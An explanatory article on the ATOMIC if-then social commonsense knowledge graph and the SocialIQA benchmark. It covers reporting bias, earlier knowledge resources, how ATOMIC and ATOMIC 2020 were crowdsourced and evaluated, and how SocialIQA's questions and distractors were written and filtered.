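# ATOMIC and SocialIQA: if-then commonsense datasets for social situations and their use in training reasoning systems

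## What is if-then social knowledge, and why write it down for machines?

ATOMIC and SocialIQA are two collections of everyday knowledge about people, released in 2019 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. ATOMIC holds 877,108 short statements about common events, covering what someone probably wanted, what they had to do first, and what tends to happen next. SocialIQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, developed from ATOMIC's events. Artificial intelligence researchers use both to give computer programs some ordinary social sense and to test whether the programs have it.

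If-then social knowledge lets people infer a good deal from a short description of an event, such as "someone calls the police." The caller probably wants to report a crime, and had to dial 911 to make the call. They will want to explain everything to the police, and they may start to panic. Other people will feel worried, and whoever takes the call will want to send officers. Most listeners would also think of the caller as responsible. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists all of these inferences under this one event. Each has the form "if X does this, then probably that." None is certain, since people also call the police by mistake or as a prank. The ATOMIC team asked for likely inferences and expected several different ones to be right at once.

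In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Social IQA*, call the inferences in their questions "closely related" to it. That caution is sensible, because general knowledge about callers is enough to guess that a typical caller feels panicky, but not to work out what one particular caller wrongly believes.

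### What people leave out of writing

A program could in principle learn social knowledge by reading text. Much earlier work took that route, usually assuming that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, checked this assumption against word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.84 million times and "breathed" 0.73 million times, so a program that treated these counts as real frequencies would conclude that people murder more often than they breathe. "Was late" occurred about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Text also misrepresents how often outcomes occur. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle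 crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme call this gap between the world and its description reporting bias. They explain it partly through the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Writers also prefer what is interesting, so they write about murder more readily than breathing. People almost never state that others do and say things for reasons, which is more or less ATOMIC's subject. A news story will report that a woman called the police without adding that she had a reason to call or that she needed a phone.

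Text still gives clues, and Gordon and Van Durme looked for them. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that a crash normally hurts someone. Gordon and Van Durme did not see these methods as a complete solution, though, and the ATOMIC team, citing their paper, decided to ask people directly. The team used crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks, in this case writing short answers to questions about an event.

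That reasoning dates from a time when programs extracted facts from text one sentence at a time. Language models work differently and may not have the same problem. A language model is a program that learns to predict missing or upcoming words. It does most of its learning in pretraining, a long first stage on a huge body of general text. Developers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further, for a shorter time, on examples of a particular kind. Because a model draws on so many contexts, it might piece together facts that no single sentence states.

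The models of 2018 and 2019 managed this only in part. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared published statistics on how often people do things with the estimates implied by BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than raw word counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate over the whole list. On a measure of distance from the true frequencies, where zero is a perfect match, the word counts scored 2.94 and the models between 3.08 and 3.77, largely because the models' estimates for rare events such as dying were even more exaggerated than those from word counts.

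Larger models did better, at least for one simple kind of fact. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colour of everyday objects. This tests for reporting bias because books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8%, each after seeing five worked examples. Colour is an easy case, and Liu and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Events seem harder. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) names reporting bias as one reason why models have trouble separating likely events from unlikely ones.

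The newest evidence comes from models that handle pictures as well as text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked at the captions such models learn from and found that people rarely write where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what came before. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of about two billion, actually describe a spatial relation. On tests of these skills, the open models they tried scored an average of 54 points below people. More data and bigger models did not close the gap, but captions from annotators told to supply the missing information did help. Kamath and colleagues also credit collections such as ATOMIC with having solved the problem for text. They don't test that claim, and the colour results suggest that scale also contributed. So the argument from reporting bias was a good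 one for the models available when ATOMIC was built, but it is weaker for later text models.

### Earlier attempts

People had been trying to give machines this sort of knowledge for more than forty years. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) proposed the script, a stored sequence of the normal steps in a familiar situation, and described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand stories. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) set out the restaurant script in full, with four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes, from entering to paying and leaving. In a story where John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless, the script supplies the skipped steps, such as John sitting down.

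But somebody has to write each script, and new situations keep arising that no script covers. In Schank's example, a man wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand him at once, though no one has a script for this. Schank therefore added a second device, the plan, which works from a person's goal to the actions that might achieve it.

Scripts also had little room for feelings. Schank described actions with a small set of primitives, such as moving somewhere, passing on information or taking in food. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, tried these primitives on 2,000 events sampled from ATOMIC and found they covered only 10%. Changes in what people want, feel or are like made up most of the rest. This is partly because ATOMIC was designed to collect wants and feelings, but Schank's primitives also covered only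 31% of GLUCOSE, a separate collection of causal explanations for short stories.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt. They believed that a machine needs common sense before it can learn more from language. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million handmade rules over some 100,000 concepts. They include "You have to be awake to eat" and a rule that nobody can remember events that haven't happened yet. Lenat remarks that saying such things aloud would probably be "confusing or insulting", a point Gordon and Van Durme made again eighteen years later.

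In the ATOMIC paper, Sap and colleagues found that 99.8% of the relations in OpenCyc, the public version of Cyc, were taxonomic (this is a kind of that), definitional or about text formatting. A typical entry classifies the left one of a pair of lung lobes as a "left object". Only 0.42% of ATOMIC's events appeared in OpenCyc. The comparison is a little unfair to Cyc. According to Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, OpenCyc gives access to only a small fraction of the full system, which remains closed to most researchers, and Lenat lists intention, belief and emotion among the things his team had to represent. Still, most outside researchers could use only OpenCyc. Cyc's logical notation was also awkward to feed into neural networks, whereas ATOMIC consists of plain English phrases.

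ConceptNet came closer to that format. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a knowledge graph, which connects words and phrases with labelled relations. Its facts come from experts, crowdsourcing and online games designed to collect them. Each entry is a triple of two phrases and the relation between them, such as "knife, used for, cutting". ATOMIC also uses triples, such as "X calls the police, xNeed, to dial 911", where xNeed labels what X had to do first.

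ConceptNet contained little inferential knowledge. By the ATOMIC team's count, only about 1% of its triples concerned causes, motives or consequences. A quarter of ATOMIC's events had a counterpart in ConceptNet, but the overlap between whole triples ranged from zero, for how others would describe a person, to 7%, for what people want. These figures depend on a rough matching of the two sets of relations, but the gap is so large that a better matching would do little to close it.

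Chaudhri and colleagues criticize ConceptNet for a different reason, arguing that triples are too simple a form for general knowledge. ATOMIC has the same weakness. Calling the police about a burglary leaves everyone involved with different feelings than calling them about a neighbour's party, but a bare triple has no place to record the reason for the call. Despite its faults, Cyc attached each rule to the contexts in which it held.

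COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. According to Andrew Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the test's official page, it has 1,000 questions, each with a premise and two options. For instance, if I knock on my neighbour's door, is he more likely to invite me in or to leave his house? Random guessing gets 50%, the chance level, so only a higher score is meaningful. The questions cover only causes and effects, not how the neighbour feels about the visit, and there are far too few of them to teach a model much.

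ATOMIC's direct predecessor is *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers. They gathered 24,716 event phrases from stories, blogs, books and lists of idioms, and replaced the people in them with placeholders such as PersonX and PersonY so that one entry could stand for many occasions. For each event, three crowdworkers judged whether PersonX had acted on purpose and, if so, listed up to three reasons. They then listed up to three feelings for PersonX and for anyone else affected. Agreement on the yes-or-no parts was only moderate, about halfway between chance and perfect. Rashkin and colleagues accepted this because they thought such questions often have several good answers. For example, someone who has just taken a test may feel relieved, stressed or both.

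Event2Mind's entry for "PersonX reports to the police" lists reasons such as catching the criminal, PersonX's feelings (anxious or worried), and other people's feelings (sad or angry). The format covers only intents and reactions, so it has no place for the phone call that had to come first, the officers who will set out, or the impression the caller makes. ATOMIC kept Event2Mind's placeholders and much of its method, but expanded the three kinds of inference to nine.

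### Material to learn from, and a test

Most earlier resources either supplied knowledge for programs to use, as Cyc and ConceptNet did, or measured whether programs had it, as COPA did. ATOMIC mainly supplies knowledge, since a language model can train on its triples. SocialIQA does both. The SocialIQA paper describes the dataset as a resource "to learn and measure" social intelligence, with 33,410 questions for training and 4,178 held back for development and testing. Each question has three options, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. The paper also uses the dataset to train models for other tests, including COPA.

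Training and testing put different demands on the data. A few bad entries may do little harm to a model that learns from hundreds of thousands. In a test, a wrong gold answer (the answer the dataset marks as correct) lowers the scores of exactly the models that got the question right. If test questions have leaked into a model's pretraining text, the model may still have learned something from them, but its score on them no longer measures whether it can reason about people. If most of the crowdworkers share one country's habits, a model trained on their answers may learn those habits as though they were universal, and a test based on their answers will mark down a model that answers as people elsewhere would.

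## How was ATOMIC built, and which inferences does it hold?

Crowdworkers wrote ATOMIC's inferences, but Sap and colleagues used a program to extract the events from blogs, Google's record of phrases in books, idioms in the online dictionary Wiktionary, and short stories that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. The program produced 24,313 base events, each made up of a verb and the words that go with it, such as "drinks dark roast in the morning".

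The program kept a verb and its details together only if the combination appeared at least five times in the stories or 100 times in the blogs. From the books, the team took only the 10,000 most frequent phrases. The program replaced details that were too rare with a blank, as in "drinks ___ in the morning", and people with placeholders, as in "PersonX buys PersonY coffee".

When an event has more than one placeholder, they may refer to the same person or to different people. "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" is probably an accident and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" probably isn't, so the two need different inferences. Three workers marked the readings of each such event that made sense. The team kept a reading if at least two workers chose it, and pairs of workers agreed 77% of the time. When Rashkin and colleagues did the same for Event2Mind, they threw out 8,406 of 17,806 candidates, including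 one in which a person punches themselves unconscious.

Asking people for the inferences avoided reporting bias in them, but the events still came from text, so ATOMIC covers the things that people often write about. Event2Mind also required phrases to contain two to four content words, which excludes "PersonX breathes". Event2Mind took 55% of its events from the short stories and 29% from books. ATOMIC uses the same sources and has almost the same number of events, so its mix of sources is probably similar.

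Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning*, a page on a site where researchers share data, reproduces the ATOMIC team's warning that events may be violent or otherwise problematic. The team kept these events so that programs could also learn what usually follows from a bad act. It removed a few badly outdated events but says it may have missed some.

### Collecting the answers

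The team then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, more than $12 an hour to answer questions about the events. It split the questions into four tasks. The first covered intentions and feelings, the second needs and wants, the third effects, and the fourth how people would describe PersonX.

Workers typed their answers freely instead of choosing from a list of categories. Sap and colleagues explain that workers need time to learn a long list, which slows collection, and that any fixed list would leave out much of what people know. *Commonsense resources*, a set of tutorial slides, describes the broader trade-off between using experts and non-experts. Experts can guarantee quality and use complex formal notation, as Cyc's did, but they are slow and need training. Non-experts writing ordinary phrases are much faster, and differences in their wording can capture finer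 shades of meaning.

On the form for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", workers first answer whether PersonX typically needs to do anything before the event. They then say what PersonX will probably want to do next, and whether the event affects anyone else, including people it doesn't mention. If they answer yes, they say what those people will probably want to do. Five of the nine relations have such a yes-or-no question, because some events are not PersonX's doing and some affect nobody else. For instance, "PersonX sees PersonX's house" has no consequences for other people.

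Up to three workers answered for each relation, and each could give up to four answers. With nine relations, an event could have at most 108 answers. The average event has 36 distinct answers.

In the published data, "none" means that a worker considered the question and gave an empty answer, while an empty list means that the worker did not annotate that relation. The example on the dataset card is the event "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain". Three of its nine lists contain answers: PersonX wanted "to have an advantage", among other things, felt pleased, smug or excited, and left others annoyed, angry or worried. These are exactly the three relations that the first task covered, so each row of the file seems to hold one worker's answers to one task. The row count fits this too, since the 249,747 rows average about ten per event, and four tasks with three workers each would give at most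 twelve. Anyone who reads a single row as the whole entry for an event will wrongly conclude that most of the knowledge is missing.

The event in that example is also a fragment, since it never states what PersonX obtains. The workers had to imagine a situation to make sense of it, and each may have imagined a different one.

### The nine relations

An x at the start of a relation's name marks an inference about PersonX, and an o marks one about others. The others may be named in the event or only implied. For instance, if Alex calls for help, somebody will probably answer.

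*(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ATOMIC's successor, gives inferences for the event "X gives Y gifts" under all nine relations, shown in the table below. The last column comes from the original ATOMIC paper and shows how often other workers judged entries of that type valid.

| Relation | What it records | "X gives Y gifts" | Content | Causal role | Judged valid |
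|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X did it | to be thoughtful | mental state | cause | 91.4% |
| xNeed | what X had to do first | buy the presents | event | cause | 82.0% |
| xAttr | how others would describe X | generous, giving | persona | stative | 78.4% |
| xReact | how X feels afterwards | good about themselves | mental state | effect | 95.2% |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | to hug Y | event | effect | 90.9% |
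| xEffect | what happens to X as a result | X gets hugged | event | effect | 83.9% |
| oReact | how others feel | appreciative | mental state | effect | 86.1% |
| oWant | what others want to do next | to open the gift | event | effect | 83.1% |
| oEffect | what happens to others | Y blushes | event | effect | 84.6% |

Sap and colleagues group the relations by content and by causal role. The content grouping has three relations about mental states, five about other events, and one about persona, meaning the kind of person X seems to be. Event2Mind already had the three mental-state relations. In the causal grouping, xIntent and xNeed are causes of the event, xAttr is stative (it describes X without being a cause or consequence), and the remaining six are effects.

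The team also separates voluntary from involuntary inferences. Intents, needs and wants are voluntary because they concern what people choose to do, while feelings, effects and attributes are involuntary. This is why ATOMIC has two relations for what X does or undergoes next. Deciding to hug Y belongs under xWant, but getting a hug in return belongs under xEffect because it is not up to X. The team later used these groupings to decide which relations should share parts of a neural network.

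Workers did not always keep effects separate from wants. One of Hwang and colleagues' examples of xEffect, for the event "X runs out of steam", is "drinks some water", which is plainly a choice. In *Dense-ATOMIC*, Shen, Wu and Xia (2022) put all the answers into the same grammatical form, which removed the only reliable difference between the two relations, the word "to" at the start of each want. They then found the relations so hard to tell apart that they merged them.

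ATOMIC records what PersonX intended and needed before an event, but not what other people did beforehand. Sap and colleagues left this out because the person acting is usually the one who causes the event. But for "PersonX accepts PersonY's apology", the most obvious precondition is that PersonY apologized, and no ATOMIC relation naturally covers it.

### Size and shape

ATOMIC has 877,108 distinct triples. Of these, 521,334 (59%) lead to other events, 212,598 (24%) to mental states and 143,176 (16%) to descriptions of persona. The triples connect 309,515 distinct phrases, the nodes of the graph, which average 2.7 words each.

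Workers repeated themselves more when describing character than when describing events. The 143,176 persona triples use only 11,495 different descriptions, nearly all of them single words such as "helpful", so each description appears about twelve times on average, compared with about twice for each event phrase.

Very little of ATOMIC's content was in ConceptNet. The ATOMIC team found an overlap of 7% or less for every relation. Hwang and colleagues later compared ATOMIC with only the commonsense portion of ConceptNet, using a different matching method, and found 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples there.

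ATOMIC is a graph made up mostly of separate clusters, each centred on one base event, with few links between them. This is because workers wrote inferences about the base events, but nobody then wrote inferences about those inferences. Shen and colleagues counted 696,321 single steps from an event to an inference in their version of the data, but only 19,231 chains of two steps and 509 of three. A program could usually get from an event such as "X asks Y to marry" to an inference such as "Y says yes", but not on to a further one such as "X smiles".

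*Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context* (2019) gives another measure of this sparseness. In the version of ATOMIC used there, nodes have an average of 2.25 incoming links. The dataset has 256,570 nodes, so nearly all possible pairs are unconnected. Shen and colleagues showed that quite a few of those pairs are related, though many are not.

They first rewrote the answers as full sentences, so that "smiles" became "Y smiles" and could itself serve as an event. They then trained a language model on the existing triples to predict which relation, if any, connects two events. To give the model examples of events that do not go together, they replaced a triple's answer with a random one. Filling in links for a sample of 100 clusters raised the number of single steps to 1.97 million and three-step chains to almost 68 million.

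The new links are less reliable than the old ones. When people checked the model's predictions on a small test set, they accepted 91% of the links within a cluster but only 62% of those between clusters, which are the links ATOMIC most lacks. The denser graph also merges relations, so it no longer distinguishes what X wants from what happens to X.

### Likely answers, and how many are right

Sap and colleagues treat the workers' answers as a distribution over likely inferences, in which some correct answers are more probable than others. For example, before drinking coffee, PersonX may have needed to brew it or to buy it, and both are common. In most other labelling tasks, such as marking the verb in a sentence, experts expect to agree on one answer.

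Two workers who give different answers may both be right, so low overlap between them does not indicate poor quality. An inference missing from ATOMIC is not necessarily false either, because three people with four lines each cannot list everything likely. The graph also gives little idea of how likely an answer is. Its 877,108 triples are distinct, so an answer that all three workers gave counts once, the same as an answer that only one gave.

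To check quality, the team asked other workers whether each answer was valid, because comparing workers' answers could not measure it. For 100 randomly chosen events, five people selected all the existing entries they thought were valid. On average they accepted 86.2%. If the sample is representative, about 120,000 of ATOMIC's entries would fail the same check.

The figures in the table above range from 78.4% for attributes to 95.2% for X's feelings. This gap nearly disappeared when Hwang and colleagues later had workers rate ATOMIC again with differently worded questions. Attributes came out at 91.0% and X's feelings at 91.3%, which does not support the idea that people agree more about how an act feels than about what it reveals of someone's character. The difference between the two checks is as large as most of the differences between relations, so the overall figure is more trustworthy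 than the ranking.

Errors in ATOMIC matter more when a program combines entries. *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) puts ATOMIC's error rate at about 10% and notes that one wrong triple can spoil many longer chains. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a chain of three triples is entirely sound only 73% of the time. Before building chains from ATOMIC 2020, the paper filtered it with Vera, a model that scores how plausible a statement is, and discarded about 10% of the triples.

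### ATOMIC 2020

ATOMIC holds knowledge about people and almost none about things, while ConceptNet is the opposite. The tutorial slides use a short story to show why a program needs both. Tom's grandmother drops her glasses and calls Tom for help, but he steps on them, and she yells at him to get her a new pair. ATOMIC can supply the fact that people yell to express anger, but the story makes little sense without knowing what glasses are for, which the slides draw from ConceptNet.

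Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC 2020 to cover both. It has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Nine are ATOMIC's social relations, seven concern physical objects and other entities, and seven concern how events relate to one another. The social relations still make up 69% of the triples. Most of the social triples came straight from ATOMIC, and the team collected another 34,000 in the same way. Researchers still use ATOMIC 2020. For example, the experiments in *Sentence Splitter* (2026) include a subset of its relations.

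The two largest additions are ObjectUse, with 165,590 triples, and HinderedBy, with 106,658. For ObjectUse, workers listed the objects that people need during an event and what they need them for. For "X eats popcorn", they named a popcorn bucket, to hold the popcorn. In a second round, the team showed workers each object and asked for an unusual but feasible use, and one worker suggested wearing the bucket as a hat.

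HinderedBy records what could stop an event, so the graph can represent some exceptions. The team turned ATOMIC's events into wishes, such as "X wants to adopt a cat", told workers that X couldn't do it, and asked why. X might be allergic to cats, there might be no pet shop nearby, or the landlord might not allow pets. The team asked for reasons outside X's control, stated as facts ("PersonX is sick", not "PersonX could be sick"). They also banned death as an answer, because it would hinder every goal.

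Several smaller relations add information that the original design lacked. For isFilledBy, workers supplied words for the blanks in ATOMIC's events, such as a cheater, a burglar or a mouse for "X catches ___ in the act". For isBefore and isAfter, they wrote a three-sentence story with the base event in the middle. These two relations record only order in time, so pushing one's luck may come before a broken nose even though the person doesn't need a broken nose or want one afterwards.

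The team also took 172,000 triples from ConceptNet, about 5% of its 3.4 million English ones. It left out dictionary knowledge such as synonyms, facts about particular places, such as Shenzhen being in China, and triples to which ConceptNet gave a low weight. It also left out many triples that it considered too easy to recover from a language model, including statements that one thing is a kind of another. Workers then checked a random 10% of what remained and accepted at least 93% of the triples that went in unedited. For three relations, workers went through the entries one by one, partly to remove prejudiced descriptions of people.

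### Comparing the graphs

To compare accuracy, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 random triples from each of four graphs. They left out Cyc because its makers had stopped offering research licences and a commercial one cost over a million dollars. Three workers who had passed a qualifying test rated each triple as always or often true, sometimes true or likely, far-fetched or never true, or invalid. The team accepted a triple if at least two of the three workers gave it either of the first two ratings.

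| Graph | How it was made | Accepted | Rejected | No judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | crowdsourcing, plus selected ConceptNet triples | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ConceptNet (commonsense portion) | mainly crowdsourcing | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| ATOMIC | crowdsourcing | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| TransOMCS | automatic extraction from text | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |

The 2.8-point gap between ATOMIC 2020 and ATOMIC is not statistically significant. The social entries do not seem to have improved either. Simple averages over the nine social relations are 88.2% for ATOMIC 2020 and 88.5% for ATOMIC. These are close, as expected, because most of the entries are the same. ATOMIC 2020 scores higher overall because many of its added relations score well, such as HinderedBy at 96.9%. ObjectUse scores lower, at 82.3%, probably because raters found some of the deliberately odd uses far-fetched.

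Other checks found a slightly lower acceptance rate for ATOMIC 2020. Workers who rated 1,000 of its triples for *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) accepted roughly 86%. People seem to accept between 85% and 91% of the entries in either version, depending on who is asked and how.

Acceptance is also a fairly generous standard. Most of the social triples that workers accepted were rated "sometimes or likely", not "always or often". Hwang and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they wanted knowledge that holds by default but that further facts can override. Their example is the suggestion that X can't write stories because X can't read, which is a reasonable guess about a stranger unless we learn that X has already written several.

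TransOMCS does much worse than the other three graphs. It contains 18.48 million triples in ConceptNet's format, derived from the grammatical structure of sentences from Wikipedia, Yelp, Reddit and other sources. *TransOMCS* (2020) concedes that the result is noisier than OMCS, the crowdsourced collection at the core of ConceptNet, but argues that its much larger coverage makes up for this. The numbers seem to support this argument at first, because if 41.7% of the triples are acceptable, TransOMCS has nearly eight million good ones, against 1.2 million in ATOMIC 2020.

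Much of that volume is of little use, though. Over 2.2 million of the triples are about "I", "you", "he", "we" or "they". TransOMCS contains only 1.3% of the triples in ATOMIC 2020, and almost none of those in ATOMIC. Workers accepted only 65.3% of even its highest-ranked entries. These results support the ATOMIC team's decision to ask people instead of using the extraction methods of 2020, but they don't show how well a modern language model would do the job.

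### Why no graph is big enough

Hwang and colleagues argue that collecting more triples will not solve the problem of coverage, because hand-built graphs will never be large enough for every situation a language program might encounter. ATOMIC 2020 contains all of ATOMIC and 47.8% of ConceptNet's commonsense portion, which makes it the widest of the four graphs, but each graph still holds much that other graphs lack.

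The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATOMIC and ConceptNet were built to record different things. The low repetition within ATOMIC is better evidence that it is far from complete. Only 15% of its phrases appear more than once, and workers who had nearly exhausted the subject would have repeated each other far more often. Some of the variety is only in the wording, since "to go home" and "to get home" count as two phrases, but this probably doesn't explain most of it. The number of possible events is also practically unlimited, so a graph with an entry for adopting a cat will probably have none for adopting a cat the week before moving abroad.

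Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the graph as training material for a language model, as well as a source that programs can look things up in. The trained model can write inferences about events that no worker saw. They propose judging a graph by how much a model learns from it, and they advise collecting knowledge that models cannot already express. By that standard, "a mango is a fruit" is a poor entry, because language models in 2020 could already produce such statements. The entry about the landlord who doesn't allow pets is much better. When the team prompted the 2019 model GPT-2 for hindrances of this kind without any extra training, people found only 1.3% of its answers plausible.

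## How were SocialIQA's questions written from ATOMIC?

SocialIQA took its events and question types from ATOMIC. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk wrote the rest, including every answer. A program therefore can't find the answers by looking up ATOMIC's triples, though a triple may well point towards the right answer.

Sap and colleagues described 44,811 questions in an early version of their paper and 37,588 in the published version, which appeared at a language-processing conference in Hong Kong in November 2019. The set shrank mainly because the team rechecked the development and test questions and removed some of them. Researchers use development questions to compare models while building them and save test questions for a final score.

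### From an event to a question

The team's example starts with the ATOMIC event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". In the first task, which paid $0.35 per event, a worker turned the event into an ordinary sentence by adding a name, filling in the blank and fixing any grammar mistakes. The result was "Alex spilled food all over the floor."

A program then generated questions about the event from templates covering ATOMIC's nine relations. For xWant, the question was "What will Alex want to do next?" The program skipped any relation that ATOMIC's workers had marked "none", so it generated no question about how others feel if the event affected nobody else.

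In the next task, a worker received the sentence and one of the questions, and expanded the sentence into a fuller context. The sentence about Alex became "Alex spilled food all over the floor and it made a huge mess." The worker could also make the question more specific. They then wrote two right answers, "mop up" and "give up and order take out", and two wrong ones. The team asked for wrong answers that resembled the right ones in topic, length and style but were subtly incorrect.

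The instructions called for a context 7 to 25 words longer than the original sentence. Most workers seem to have stayed near the minimum, since contexts in the early version average only about 14 words. Alex's context is six words longer than the original sentence.

Even a few extra words often settle the answer, though. In another question, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator. Because the elevator is small and the contact is accidental, readers can rule out flirting and conclude that Tracy was squeezing in.

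### The six types of question

Sap and colleagues sorted the questions into six types. They merged each pair of relations that differ only in whether they concern X or other people, so xWant and oWant both became "wants". The table below shows the merged relations, with counts for the 1,954 development questions from Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*

| Type | ATOMIC relations | What it asks | Typical wording | Development questions |
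|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | xWant (338), oWant (230) | what someone will want to do next | "What will Kai want to do next?" | 568 (29%) |
| Reactions | xReact (223), oReact (192) | how someone feels afterwards | "How would Robin feel afterwards?" | 415 (21%) |
| Descriptions | xAttr | what kind of person X seems to be | "How would you describe Alex?" | 287 (15%) |
| Motivations | xIntent | why X did it | "Why did Sydney do this?" | 238 (12%) |
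| Needs | xNeed | what X had to do beforehand | "What does Remy need to do before this?" | 228 (12%) |
| Effects | xEffect (99), oEffect (119) | what happens to someone as a result | "What will happen to Sasha?" | 218 (11%) |

Half of the questions ask what someone will want or feel after the event. Only 28% are about anyone other than the person who acts, partly because ATOMIC has six relations for PersonX and three for others.

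### Question switching

People asked to write wrong answers tend to leave traces in them, which may include more negations or a gloomier tone. A model can learn to spot these traces, known as annotation artifacts, and pick the right answer without understanding the situation. The handwritten wrong answers in SocialIQA had this problem.

To solve this, the team collected wrong answers by asking workers to write two right answers to a different question about the same context. For Alex's spill, the new question was "What did Alex need to do before this?", and the answers were "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both make sense before the spill, but they are wrong answers to the original question, because someone who has just dropped their dinner wouldn't want slippery hands next. Sap and colleagues call these question-switching answers.

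The new question always came from a different relation in the same group. There were three groups:

- xWant, oWant, xNeed and xIntent
- xReact, oReact and xAttr
- xEffect and oEffect

The answers within a group have similar grammatical forms. Answers about wants, needs and intents describe something a person might do or aim at, such as "get ready to eat", while answers about feelings and character are usually adjectives. If a question about what Alex will want to do next had "embarrassed" as an option, a model could rule it out by grammar alone.

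Most of these swaps change either the time or the person. A question about what X wants next may be paired with an answer about what X did beforehand, or about what somebody else wants. In one question, Kai gives Ash some bread for a sandwich, and the reader has to say how Kai feels. The gold answer is that Kai is glad to have helped. The other options, being appreciative and being pleased to get something to eat, fit Ash much better and look like answers to a question about how others feel.

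The team first compared the style of the answers by counting emotional words with a standard dictionary. It expressed the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. A d below 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The handwritten wrong answers were more negative than the right answers by 0.43, while the question-switching answers were more negative by only about 0.05. For the published paper, the team compared the answers on valence (how pleasant the words are), arousal (how intense they are) and dominance (how much control they suggest). Question-switching answers and right answers differed by at most 0.1 on each.

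This is good evidence that question switching solves the problem of tone, but it provides little evidence about other possible traces, such as how specific an answer is or which phrases recur as right answers.

Question switching also has a weakness, because the right answer to one question can also be right for another. If Alex spills food at a dinner party, both Alex and the guests may want to clean it up. The overlap is probably greatest between questions about feelings and character, since a person who seems proud often feels proud. The method depends on later checks to catch such cases.

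Other researchers have since adopted the technique. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) introduced a test based on online posts, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the right answers from the five most widely accepted replies to each post. Some of the wrong answers came from question switching, and others were "reversed answers", which are reasonable but take a different stance from the right answer. Both kinds differed from the right answers by less than 0.1. This is less impressive for the reversed answers, because the same model wrote both them and the right answers.

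### From six answers to three options

Each question now had two right answers and four wrong ones, but the finished version needed only one right and two wrong. The team picked the right answer at random, then chose the two wrong answers that followed least from it, since an option that follows from the right answer is probably right too. If "mop up" is the right answer, for example, "clean the floor" would be an unfair distractor.

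In the early version of the paper, the finished question about Alex offers the answers "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess". Neither wrong answer came from question switching, so both must be handwritten. The selection rule did not require one of each kind, and the paper does not report how many wrong answers came from question switching. The standard data file doesn't show this either. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "social_i_qa"*, each entry contains only the context, the question, three answers and a label for the correct one. Another version of the file adds the ATOMIC relation and the person the question is about.

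The rule also let through some unfair distractors. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes a SocialIQA question about Tracy, who takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone. The options for describing Tracy are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". If "giving" is the gold answer, "very generous" follows from it, and vice versa.

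Next, three workers answered each question, and the option most of them chose became the gold answer. The team threw out questions without a majority, about 2% of the total in the early version. Agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five more workers then checked each development and test question.

The team also removed development and test questions that a neural network could answer from style alone. They used a lighter form of the filter from *WinoGrande* (2019), a test in which programs work out what a pronoun refers to. The WinoGrande filter trains 64 simple classifiers on samples of 10,000 questions and scores each question by how often the classifiers get it right. It discards up to 500 of the questions that score above 75%, then repeats the process with the rest. It stops when a round removes fewer than 500 questions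 or leaves fewer than 10,000.

The table shows how much the development and test sets shrank between the two versions.

| | Early version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 33,871 | 33,410 |
| Development questions | 5,369 | 1,954 |
| Test questions | 5,571 | 2,224 |
| BERT-large, development accuracy | 77.2% | 66.0% |

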